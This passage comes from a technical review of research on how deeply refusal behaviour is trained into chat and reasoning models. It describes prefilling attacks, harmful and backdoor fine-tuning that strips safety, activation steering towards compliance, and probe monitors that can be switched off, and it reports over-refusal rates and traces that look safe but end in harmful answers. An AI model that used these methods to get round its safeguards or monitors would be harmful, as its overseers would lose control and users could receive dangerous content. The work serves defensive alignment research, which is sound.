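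This works because the header makes a position deep in the answer resemble the start of a new reply, where safety training has had the most effect. The method therefore relies on alignment that is still shallow. With this method, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused in 79% to 94% of cases after 500 harmful tokens were prefilled.

A second version avoids the extra writing by running a probe on the model's internal activations at the inserted header. It stops the output if the probe classifies it as harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on harmful and harmless answers, sampled every 25 tokens. It caught 99.7% to 100% of the harmful Gemma outputs at 500 tokens and flagged 0.4% of the answers on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Probing the most recently written token instead of the header was consistently less accurate.

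Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, write reasoning traces. On the DeepSeek model, inserting the header was less effective at eliciting refusals, but the probe still caught nearly everything. For gpt-oss-120b, the inserted header includes the marker that opens the final answer, so the model has to answer without any further reasoning. However, the prefilled text came from harmful answers, and a trace that is drifting towards compliance may look quite different. For example, it may discuss the dangers of a request at length before it reaches any harmful detail.

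### Recovering from a flawed trace

Recovering from a flawed reasoning trace is different from recovering from a harmful answer. When a harmful answer has run for 40 tokens, the user already has part of what they asked for, and the best continuation is to stop. A flawed trace has not yet led to a reply, so the model can keep reasoning, reverse its conclusion and still give a safe final answer. Such reversals are also natural text for a reasoning model, which often writes "wait" and revises an earlier step. A trace can also be flawed in the opposite direction, by leading towards refusing a harmless request.

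Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how much models follow a trace that another model has started. They used distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Their score is the share of final answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% with its own reasoning, but 35.1% when it continued from the first 200 words of a trace by the least safe model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model's score rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the larger model's traces. Prefilling itself doesn't explain these changes, because both models scored about the same as usual when the researchers prefilled them with their own traces.

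Their training method, RECAP, uses such flawed openings in reinforcement learning. Half of the safety-related prompts come with a prefilled trace of about 500 words that points the wrong way. For a harmful request, a weakly aligned model wrote the prefix and its reasoning leans towards compliance. For a harmless one, the prefix comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusal. The model then finishes the trace and writes a final answer. It does this 16 times for each prompt, and output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$ that depends only on the request and the final answer. The training signal for its tokens is

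$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})},$$

so outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Only the tokens after the prefix count. As with the triplets, the model learns to continue from flawed text without learning to write it.

In this method, the model has to find the words of the recovery by trial and error, whereas the triplets supply them. The training algorithm, a published method called DAPO, discards a prompt if all 16 outputs earn zero. If failures earn zero and a model recovers from a certain prefix in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 will contain at least one recovery about 56% of the time. At a 1% recovery rate, that falls to about 15%. By this reasoning, RECAP should work best on models that already recover occasionally.

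The table gives results for the distilled Llama-8B model. "Supervised" means ordinary supervised training and "DAPO" means ordinary reinforcement learning, both on the same prompts but without flawed prefixes. The prefilled test uses 200-word openings from a model that was not used in the training.

| Distilled Llama-8B | Original | Supervised | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
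| StrongREJECT with a flawed trace prefilled, safe answers | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, helpfulness | 90.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH500, correct answers | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Reinforcement learning without flawed prefixes accounts for more than half of the improvement under prefilling. Adding the prefixes closes most of the remaining gap. The prefixes also help on WildJailbreak, which hides the harmful intent in the request and does not prefill the trace. On XSTest, RECAP avoided the over-refusal that the other two methods caused. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar safety gains, but its XSTest score was 96.8% with or without the prefixes.

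Safety depended considerably on how many prompts were prefilled and on whether the prefixes were harmful or safe. When Peng and colleagues prefilled every safety prompt instead of half, safety scores were lower than at intermediate shares, apparently because the model no longer learned to begin a safe trace by itself. Qi and colleagues guard against the same problem by setting $k = 0$ for half of their examples. Safe prefixes were worse than none, because the model could earn its reward by following them.

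To locate the recovery within the trace, Peng and colleagues also recorded where the model first questioned its own reasoning on the prefilled StrongREJECT test. This happened in the first quarter of the text the model wrote after the injected prefix in 31.1% of cases, in the second quarter in 32.1%, in the third in 24.8% and in the last in 12.0%. A monitor or constraint that covers only the first words after the prefix would miss most of these moments.

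The model can also recover without further reasoning. In one attack, the researchers replaced the entire trace with a flawed one, so the model had to begin its final answer immediately. It still answered safely in 98.1% of cases, compared with 70.3% after training with DAPO alone. RECAP therefore strengthens refusal at the start of the final answer as well as inside the trace.

### Training on reasons as well as refusals

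Recovery training shows the model a mistake and rewards the model for correcting it. A simpler option is to add reasoning to ordinary safety examples, so that the model explains why a request is harmful or harmless before it answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared this with plain refusal training on three base models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. Both versions used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. The researchers also trained each model with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, on a somewhat different dataset. Each cell gives the results for plain training, training with reasoning, and ORPO, in that order.

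| Base model | StrongREJECT, ASR | WildJailbreak, ASR | XSTest, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 6.7% / 1.2% | 47.8% / 45.3% / 21.8% | 59.6% / 42.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% / 7.9% / 0.0% | 44.2% / 38.6% / 3.4% | 36.0% / 0.8% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 4.3% / 3.8% | 35.3% / 36.6% / 18.8% | 62.4% / 24.0% / 32.0% |

Llama and Gemma did much better on StrongREJECT after training with reasoning than after training on plain refusals, but the improvement on WildJailbreak was much smaller. The most consistent benefit of reasoning was lower over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on rationales also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements or on both, with safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. However, training with reasoning may make models less accurate on general-knowledge questions. In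 Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments, Gemma's accuracy on a set of these questions was 40% to 44% after training with reasoning and 53% to 55% after plain training.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction at each layer from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, plain training and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to those from training with reasoning. After training with reasoning, the harmful–harmless difference in Llama and Qwen grew gradually from layer to layer instead of peaking in the middle layers. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is less concentrated.

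The depth here is in layers of the network, whereas deep safety alignment in Qi and colleagues' sense concerns positions in the output. A model's refusal could be spread over many layers and still be determined at the first token. The attacks in the table rewrite only the request, so they don't show whether these models can recover from a harmful start to their output.

### Recovery and resistance to fine-tuning

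Every result so far in this section is for a model whose weights stay fixed during the attack. Fine-tuning is a different problem because it changes the weights. Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ refuses a harmful request after $k$ tokens of harmful output. The model recovers from a harmful start if $R_k(\theta)$ is high for $k > 0$. It resists fine-tuning if $R_0(\theta')$, the probability that it refuses with no harmful prefix, is still high after further training changes its weights to $\theta'$.

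Neither property guarantees the other. Constrained fine-tuning aims to keep $R_0(\theta')$ high but does not raise $R_k$. Recovery training raises $R_k(\theta)$, but its effect on $R_0(\theta')$ has to be measured.

Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on the deepened Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) without prefilling for the original model, followed by the deepened one.

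| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% / 55.2% | 89.4% / 51.5% | 4.6% / 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% / 53.9% | 44.8% / 37.0% | 8.1% / 3.0% |
| Backdoor with trigger | 90.9% / 80.0% | 80.5% / 83.6% | 10.9% / 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% / 2.1% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 3.2% / 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% / 3.8% | 3.3% / 1.5% | 3.2% / 0.9% |
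| GSM8k | 3.3% / 0.9% | 2.9% / 0.9% | 2.0% / 0.3% |

After fine-tuning on harmless data, the deepened model kept nearly all of its refusals, although the original model kept almost as many with warm-up alone. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the deepened model still lost most of its safety, and Qi and colleagues say it remains vulnerable. The constraint preserved much more safety against these attacks than the deepening did, and combining the two was not consistently better than using the constraint alone.

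The loss functions offer a possible explanation for why harmful data is so effective, but the experiments did not test it. A recovery example teaches the model to refuse after the context $(x, h_{\le k})$. A harmful fine-tuning example contains the same kind of context at every position, with the next harmful token as the target, so it trains directly against recovery. The deepened model also gives those later tokens a lower probability than the original did, and low-probability targets produce large gradients, so each step can undo more of the safety training, although there is more of it to undo. Samsum and SQL Create Context contain no harmful contexts, so they can weaken recovery only indirectly.

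Even indirect weakening can be severe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the deepened Gemma-2-9B-IT on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, and measured whether its ability to recover survived, $R_k(\theta')$. After 100 harmful tokens, the model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and about 10% of the time after 50 training steps. They attribute such losses to conflicting objectives, since training on ordinary instruction data rewards smooth continuation, while recovery requires an abrupt break.

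This is consistent with the low ASRs on harmless data in the table, because the models and datasets differ and Qi and colleagues tested ordinary requests without a prefix. A fine-tuned model could pass their test even if it had lost most of its ability to refuse after a harmful start, much as a shallowly aligned model passes standard safety tests. A developer who deepens a model's alignment and then fine-tunes it would need to repeat the prefilling test afterwards.

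Zhang and colleagues' probe held up much better. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, it still stopped more than 99% of outputs with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The activations evidently still differed between harmful and harmless text after the model had stopped acting on the difference. But the protection comes from the program that runs the probe, so anyone who controls the software serving the model can switch it off.

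## Evidence that refusal is settled at the start of the trace

A constraint on a reasoning model's first few output tokens covers only the opening words of its trace. That might be enough if whether the model will refuse is largely settled by the time it writes them. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that this is nearly true of current reasoning models. They could predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, and most of the later reasoning did not change that outcome. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, link unsafe answers to a sharp drop in the model's refusal signal at the same position. Both papers give good reasons to think the start of the trace matters, but neither shows that the outcome is fixed there.

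### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested four models with public weights: Olmo-3-7B-Think, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected one output for each of 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts disguise their intent, and the harmless ones tend to trigger refusals. The researchers ran four safety classifiers on each final answer and counted it as a refusal if at least three labelled it as one.

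At each token, the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Ri and colleagues took the final layer's hidden state at the first token of the trace, reduced it to 100 dimensions, and trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe on held-out prompts. Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

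The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 across the four models. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, ranged from 76.3% to 87.8%. As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a second probe that received only the identity of the first token. The table compares the two probes on harmful and harmless prompts combined, which gives slightly higher scores than the range above.

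| Model | Hidden state, AUROC | Token identity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

The first word itself predicts almost nothing about refusal, probably because these models start most traces similarly. Yang and colleagues sampled answers to harmful requests from two other reasoning models and found that the vast majority opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In a chat model, by contrast, a refusal is often recognizable from its first word. Constrained fine-tuning limits changes in token probabilities, so in a reasoning model it could keep "Okay" as the likely first word without preserving the part of the hidden state that predicts refusal.

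The refusal signal appears before the model writes anything. Ri and colleagues trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt and found that predictions were weak through most of it but improved sharply near the end.

They also measured how well the hidden states separate the two outcomes later in the trace. At each of 100 evenly spaced positions $t$, they computed

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)},$$

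where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average hidden states for traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and the denominator is the variance within the two groups. The ratio was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five further models showed the same valley, including Qwen3-32B, the largest that Ri and colleagues examined. The dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses track of the outcome. Traces cover very different content halfway through, and this may simply add variance within each group.

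The earlier *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) also found that a linear probe could predict the safety of the final answer from early segments of the trace. Given the complete trace, a probe predicted safety better than human readers and GPT-4.1 did, partly because some traces describe a request as illegal but still lead to a harmful answer.

### A predictable outcome can still change

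Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time on half of all prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that only identified which half a prompt belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 90%, close to the measured values. But on every prompt, one output in ten would differ from the probe's prediction because of something that happened after the first token.

No probe at the first trace token can distinguish two traces that answer the same prompt and begin with the same token, such as "Okay", because the hidden state there depends only on the prompt and that token. If one trace ends in refusal and the other in compliance, the difference must have arisen later in the output.

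The high AUROC therefore shows mainly that refusal varies from prompt to prompt and that the hidden state reflects this variation. The probe does more than recognise harmful requests, since a predictor that knew only whether each prompt was harmful or harmless would reach an estimated balanced accuracy of about 55% to 65%, based on the models' published refusal rates. But the probe could still be picking up finer features of the prompt, such as its topic or style. A classifier trained on the prompt text would have been a useful comparison, but Ri and colleagues' text control used only the first word of the trace.

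A model can also notice a danger without deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used a readout that puts medical language models' internal processing into words. In 14 cases where a model refused an unsafe request, the readout expressed a safety concern in 11 while the model was still processing the request, but contained refusal language that early in only five. Once the model was writing its output, refusal language appeared in all 14. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but no refusal formed, and the model complied. The sample is small, but Zhang and colleagues' finding that their probe still worked after harmful fine-tuning supports the same distinction.

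### How much the answer varies after part of the trace

To find out what the trace contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every truncated trace $m$ they generated eight final answers and recorded the share that were refusals, $q_{m,B}$, where $B$ is the fraction of the trace that they kept. They call the following average the continuation variance:

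$$V(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1 - q_{m,B})\big].$$

A truncated trace contributes 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If a coin toss decided each answer, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. In all four models, the measured average was already below 0.2 with the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the prefix grew. Ri and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning mostly continues in the direction set by the opening.

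An average of 0.2 still leaves some room for change. It could mean that each truncated trace leads to its more likely outcome about 94% of the time, or that 23% of the truncated traces are equally likely to lead to either outcome while the rest determine it completely.

A low value doesn't show when the outcome became fixed, either. If $\bar q$ is the refusal rate for one prompt across all its truncated traces, then

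$$4\bar q(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[4 q_m(1-q_m)\big] + 4\operatorname{Var}_m(q_m).$$

The left side measures how much the outcome varies overall. The first term on the right is the continuation variance, and the second is the variation between traces. If four of the eight traces always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance, the continuation variance is zero, even though refusal and compliance were equally likely before the trace began.

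Ri and colleagues don't report the variance given the prompt alone, which is the comparison needed to separate these cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues made this comparison and found that fixing a complete trace substantially reduced the spread of outcomes in all four models they tested, so the choice of trace matters for at least some prompts.

The shortest prefix is also much longer than the stretch that a first-token defence protects. Qi and colleagues' version of constrained fine-tuning tightly constrains only the first five tokens, while 20% of an 800-token trace is 160 tokens. Ri and colleagues allowed traces of up to 16,384 tokens, for which the 20% prefix is almost 3,300 tokens, although few traces were that long. The continuation variance at 20% would look the same whether the outcome of an 800-token trace became fixed at token 3 or at token 150.

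Another difficulty is that the model seems to have answered straight after the cut, without writing the rest of the trace. Ri and colleagues describe a related experiment on shorter traces this way. If so, the test measures how consistent the answers are at each stopping point. A model could refuse consistently after 20% of the trace and comply consistently after all of it, and the continuation variance would be low both times. Answers did shift somewhat in the related experiment. As the trace grew longer, most of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Forcing the models to continue past where they would naturally have stopped made little further difference.

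### Switching the trace off

Ri and colleagues also generated 32 outputs per prompt with the trace and 32 without it. The majority outcome was the same either way for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

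This result suggests that reasoning does not make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence that the trace has no effect, since switching the trace on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, were much safer with the trace off. With it on, they answered 54% to 64% of the harmful requests in the paper's WildJailbreak test. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lose safety only once the trace is enabled. The comparison can't show which part of the trace is responsible, because turning it off removes the first few words along with the rest.

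### Changes of stance within the trace

In a reasoning trace, a sentence about a request's risks is often followed by one about how to help, as though the model were weighing the request. Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes affect the answer. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, then had three commercial language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. The labels are reasonably reliable. In a check on 436 traces, all three models agreed on 64.4% of the sentences and gave three different labels to only 1.3%.

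Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched stance at least once. For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the trace off just before it and again at the end of the new stance, then generated 100 final answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers generated from before the switch already agreed.

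| Model | Swings per trace | Swings per trace with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The few swings that affected the answer nearly always moved it in the expected direction. GPT-OSS-20B changed stance least often, but its swings were the most likely to affect the answer, with roughly 28% doing so compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that OpenAI taught the model to reason about safety policies in its trace. This training may explain the pattern, but the four models compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

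The test could have missed a real effect, because with 100 answers on each side, a standard test would detect a change from a 50% refusal rate only if it were about 14 percentage points or more. The result also doesn't show that the decision is made at the first token. By the time a swing occurs, the model has usually written several sentences, any of which could have fixed the outcome. Most traces contain no swing, so the test doesn't show how those traces reached their answers.

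Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only open-weight models of moderate size, and that much larger ones might behave differently. They measured refusal and compliance on single prompts, so they didn't test deception, privacy or longer conversations. They also don't know when in training the early signal arises. This matters because a signal from pretraining might survive fine-tuning better than one from a brief round of safety training.

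### A drop in the refusal signal at the first token

Reasoning models often comply with harmful requests, even though they may register the harm before they start writing. Yang and colleagues propose that this happens because the refusal signal collapses at the first generated token. They studied three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B) and compared each with a chat model from the same family.

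They began by finding refusal directions in the chat model. Using harmful prompts and lightly edited harmless versions, they identified 200 attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, that most affected whether the model would open with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then disabled those heads and recorded how the hidden state changed at each layer $l$. The direction $v_l$ points the opposite way, so it represents what the heads normally add at that layer. The refusal projection strength at position $t$ is the average, over all $L$ layers, of the hidden state's component along this direction:

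$$S_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l.$$

A direction taken from one model may have no effect in another, so Yang and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the reasoning models' behaviour. Pushing R1-8B's activations towards refusal lowered its attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and pushing them away from refusal raised it to 75%. For R1-7B, the rate started at 59%, fell to 27% with the first change and rose to 87% with the second.

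While the models processed a harmful prompt, the reasoning model's refusal projection stayed fairly close to the chat model's. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection remained high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. To compare the size of the effect across pairs, Yang and colleagues took the gap $G_t = S_t^{\text{chat}} - S_t^{\text{reasoning}}$ at the last prompt position ($t=-1$) and at the first generated token ($t=0$), and computed

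$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\tfrac14\big(|S_{-1}^{\text{chat}}| + |S_{-1}^{\text{reasoning}}| + |S_0^{\text{chat}}| + |S_0^{\text{reasoning}}|\big)}.$$

For example, if the chat model's projection stays at 1.0 while the reasoning model's falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the gap grows by 0.6. The average size of the four values is 0.75, so $R$ is 80%. Each result in the table is an average over 100 harmful prompts.

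| Chat model and reasoning model | Widening of the gap, R | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-8B | 189% | 180% to 200% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-7B | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and R1-14B | 100% | 91% to 109% |

The gap widened in all three pairs, but the amount it widened doesn't match how unsafe the models are. R1-7B had by far the smallest increase, yet it answered more harmful requests than R1-8B on both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

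The chat models are also imperfect baselines. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek made R1-8B from Llama-3.1-8B and R1-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so neither was trained from the chat model it is compared with. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch for R1-7B. The gap is therefore between two models with separate training histories, and it doesn't show that reasoning training removed a refusal signal the model once had.

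The directions may also be a poor measure of refusal in reasoning models. Yang and colleagues built them from heads that influence whether the first word is "Sure" or "I". Chat models often open a refusal with "I", but a reasoning model normally opens its trace with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse. In the final layer of one reasoning model, "Okay" and "Alright" together had almost all of the probability and "I" had almost none. Part of the drop may therefore reflect how these models begin a trace rather than whether they will refuse.

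Yang and colleagues' results give some support to this reading. R1-8B's projection also fell at the first token on harmless prompts, though R1-7B's stayed fairly stable. On harmful prompts, words such as "Okay" rose to the top of the predictions in the last layers both when the model eventually refused and when it complied. The researchers also measured how much words in the prompt influenced the opening word. In the reasoning model, the most influential instruction word or formatting token, such as "write", had about 3.3 times the influence of the most influential harmful word when the trace ended in refusal, and 3.5 times when it ended in a harmful answer. In the chat model, the ratios were 1.9 and 2.2. The reasoning model's first token seems to depend mainly on the instruction to produce something, and to almost the same degree in safe and unsafe outputs.

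Yang and colleagues limit their claim to failures in which the model recognises the risk but doesn't refuse. They suggest that strong jailbreaks may work earlier, by preventing the model from recognising the harm. For poorly aligned reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) places the critical drop in refusal at the other end of the trace, just before the final answer.

Interventions at the start of the trace can still change the outcome. Yang and colleagues made R1-7B and R1-8B safer by forcing a safety-related word at the first position, and *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* reports that a brief reminder within the first few reasoning steps can steer a trace back to safety. These experiments are good evidence that the opening of the trace strongly influences refusal. They also count against the idea that the prompt has already determined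 whether the model will refuse, because a few added words would then make no difference.

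## Evidence that later reasoning changes the outcome

A few words added at the start of a trace can make a model refuse, so for at least some requests the outcome is not yet decided at that point. To find out when it is decided, researchers have compared answers from different traces, regenerated traces from partway through, and altered a model's activations while keeping its trace fixed. The first sentence of the trace often settles the outcome in one distilled model, but in other models and experiments the outcome still depends on what comes later.

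### Answers from the same trace and from different traces

If the prompt determines whether a model refuses, answers from different traces should agree as closely as answers from the same trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four models by sampling five traces for each prompt and five final answers from each trace. Their main dataset has 1,946 prompts from five safety benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. GPT-OSS-20B refused most of these, so they added 500 borderline prompts for this experiment, bringing the total to 2,446.

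A judge model scored each final answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the trace. A refusal scored 0, and any other answer received the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness. For each prompt, the researchers computed the standard deviation of this compliance score across all 25 answers, then across the five answers from each trace. The table gives averages over all prompts.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and trace |
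|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed cut the average spread by about half in the two R1 models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. From a given finished trace, GPT-OSS-20B almost always gave the same kind of answer.

Part of the decrease comes from comparing 25 answers with five, because small samples tend to show less spread. If a model complied fully with a prompt 4% of the time and refused otherwise, regardless of its trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.15 across 25 answers and about half that across five. The averages for the R1 models and Qwen3-8B may therefore overstate the influence of the trace. Sample size can't explain the much larger drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

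It also can't explain the prompts for which some traces always led to refusal and others always led to compliance. For one request about identity theft, R1-8B gave ten answers after each of five traces. It refused every time after three of the traces and complied fully every time after the other two. The prompt was the same, so something in the traces must have made the difference.

### Regenerating the trace from each sentence

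To locate that difference, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts each for R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall but no more than 0.03 on average within a trace. With five valid traces, this typically means that two or three led to compliance and the rest to refusal. After each sentence of a trace, they had the model write the rest of the trace and a final answer ten times. A wide spread among the ten results means that reasoning after that sentence can still change the outcome.

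In R1-8B the spread fell sharply near the start of the trace, often nearly disappearing after one sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B it narrowed gradually over the trace, so later sentences still mattered on these prompts.

The researchers then took opening sentences from R1-8B's traces and generated 15 completions from each. They gave the same sentences to R1-7B, which DeepSeek had distilled from the same larger model. The table shows average compliance scores for the identity-theft request. All five sentences begin with "Okay, so".

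| Part of the opening sentence | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "this really concerning question where someone is asking" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "how to educate someone on how to commit identity theft" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "how someone could commit identity theft using a stolen credit card" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "how someone might commit identity theft using stolen credit cards" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

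The first and last sentences in the table mean nearly the same thing and differ from the third word onwards. One continues "someone is asking me" and led R1-8B to refuse in all 15 completions. The other continues "I'm trying to figure out" and led it to comply almost fully. The refusal rate is a little uncertain because the sample is small. A model that complied 18% of the time would still refuse in all 15 completions about 5% of the time.

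Of the 28 opening sentences that the researchers print for six prompts, nine describe someone as asking for the content. After those nine, R1-8B's average score was never above 0.07 and R1-7B's was never above 0.15. After the other 19, R1-8B's averages ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Describing the request as coming from another person, rather than taking it up as a problem to solve, may help these models refuse. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and six selected prompts aren't enough to establish it.

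Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned similar associations from their shared teacher. The researchers transferred sentences only from R1-8B to R1-7B and did not test the teacher.

Even in R1-8B, the first sentence of a response did not always determine the outcome. After one first sentence responding to a request for a tutorial on stealing personal information, the average score was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

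### A drop at the end of the trace

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues looked for refusal in the model's activations instead of its text. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the trace, using refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench as positive examples and ordinary answers to harmless requests as negative ones. The probe outputs a refusal score between 0 and 1 and was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

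They then applied the probe at every position from the first token of the prompt to the end of the trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score on harmful requests rose gradually and levelled off at about the level seen in well-aligned related models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the trace. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and in some cases the score rose.

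Yin and colleagues interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end, but high scores in the middle of the trace could also mean that the model recognises the harm without having decided how to respond. In the probe's training data, every refusal answers a harmful request and every normal answer follows a harmless one, so a probe that detected only harmful content would separate the two groups just as well. The researchers also trained the probe only on final positions, which makes its scores earlier in the trace harder to interpret.

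Single-token readings are also noisy. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict harmful answers in seven reasoning models. When a probe used only the current token, its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Pooling information over all the tokens so far made the readings much more stable and raised the average AUROC from 72.0% to 92.5%. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise from the cliff, but a sudden drop in a single trace would be weak evidence that the decision had changed.

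With pooled readings, the average curves for safe and harmful answers began to separate around where the prompt ended and the trace began. The predicted probability of harm fell clearly when the answer would be safe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the trace appeared safe but the final answer was harmful.

Yin and colleagues also provide causal evidence. They estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens, and found a few in the deeper layers that strongly lowered it. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without this change, R1-8B and R1-7B had rates of 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench, and 19.0% and 38.0% on WildJailbreak.

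These heads evidently contribute to compliance, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so only at the end. The intervention scales down a head's output over the whole sequence, so it could also change how the model reasons earlier. The reported results cover only refusal scores and attack success, so they don't show whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests. Yin and colleagues warn that switching off many heads can make the output collapse and that the intervention may interfere with other abilities.

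Shortening the trace gives simpler evidence that later reasoning matters. When the researchers cut the trace off early and forced an answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. In these models, the later part of the trace tends to make compliance more likely. The results don't show which sentences have this effect.

### Changing activations with the trace kept, removed or rewritten

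A reasoning trace can also help keep a model refusing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested R1-8B on 100 JailbreakBench requests that it normally refused. They computed a direction from the difference between the model's average activations on refused harmful requests and on harmless ones, then shifted its activations along that direction to steer it towards compliance.

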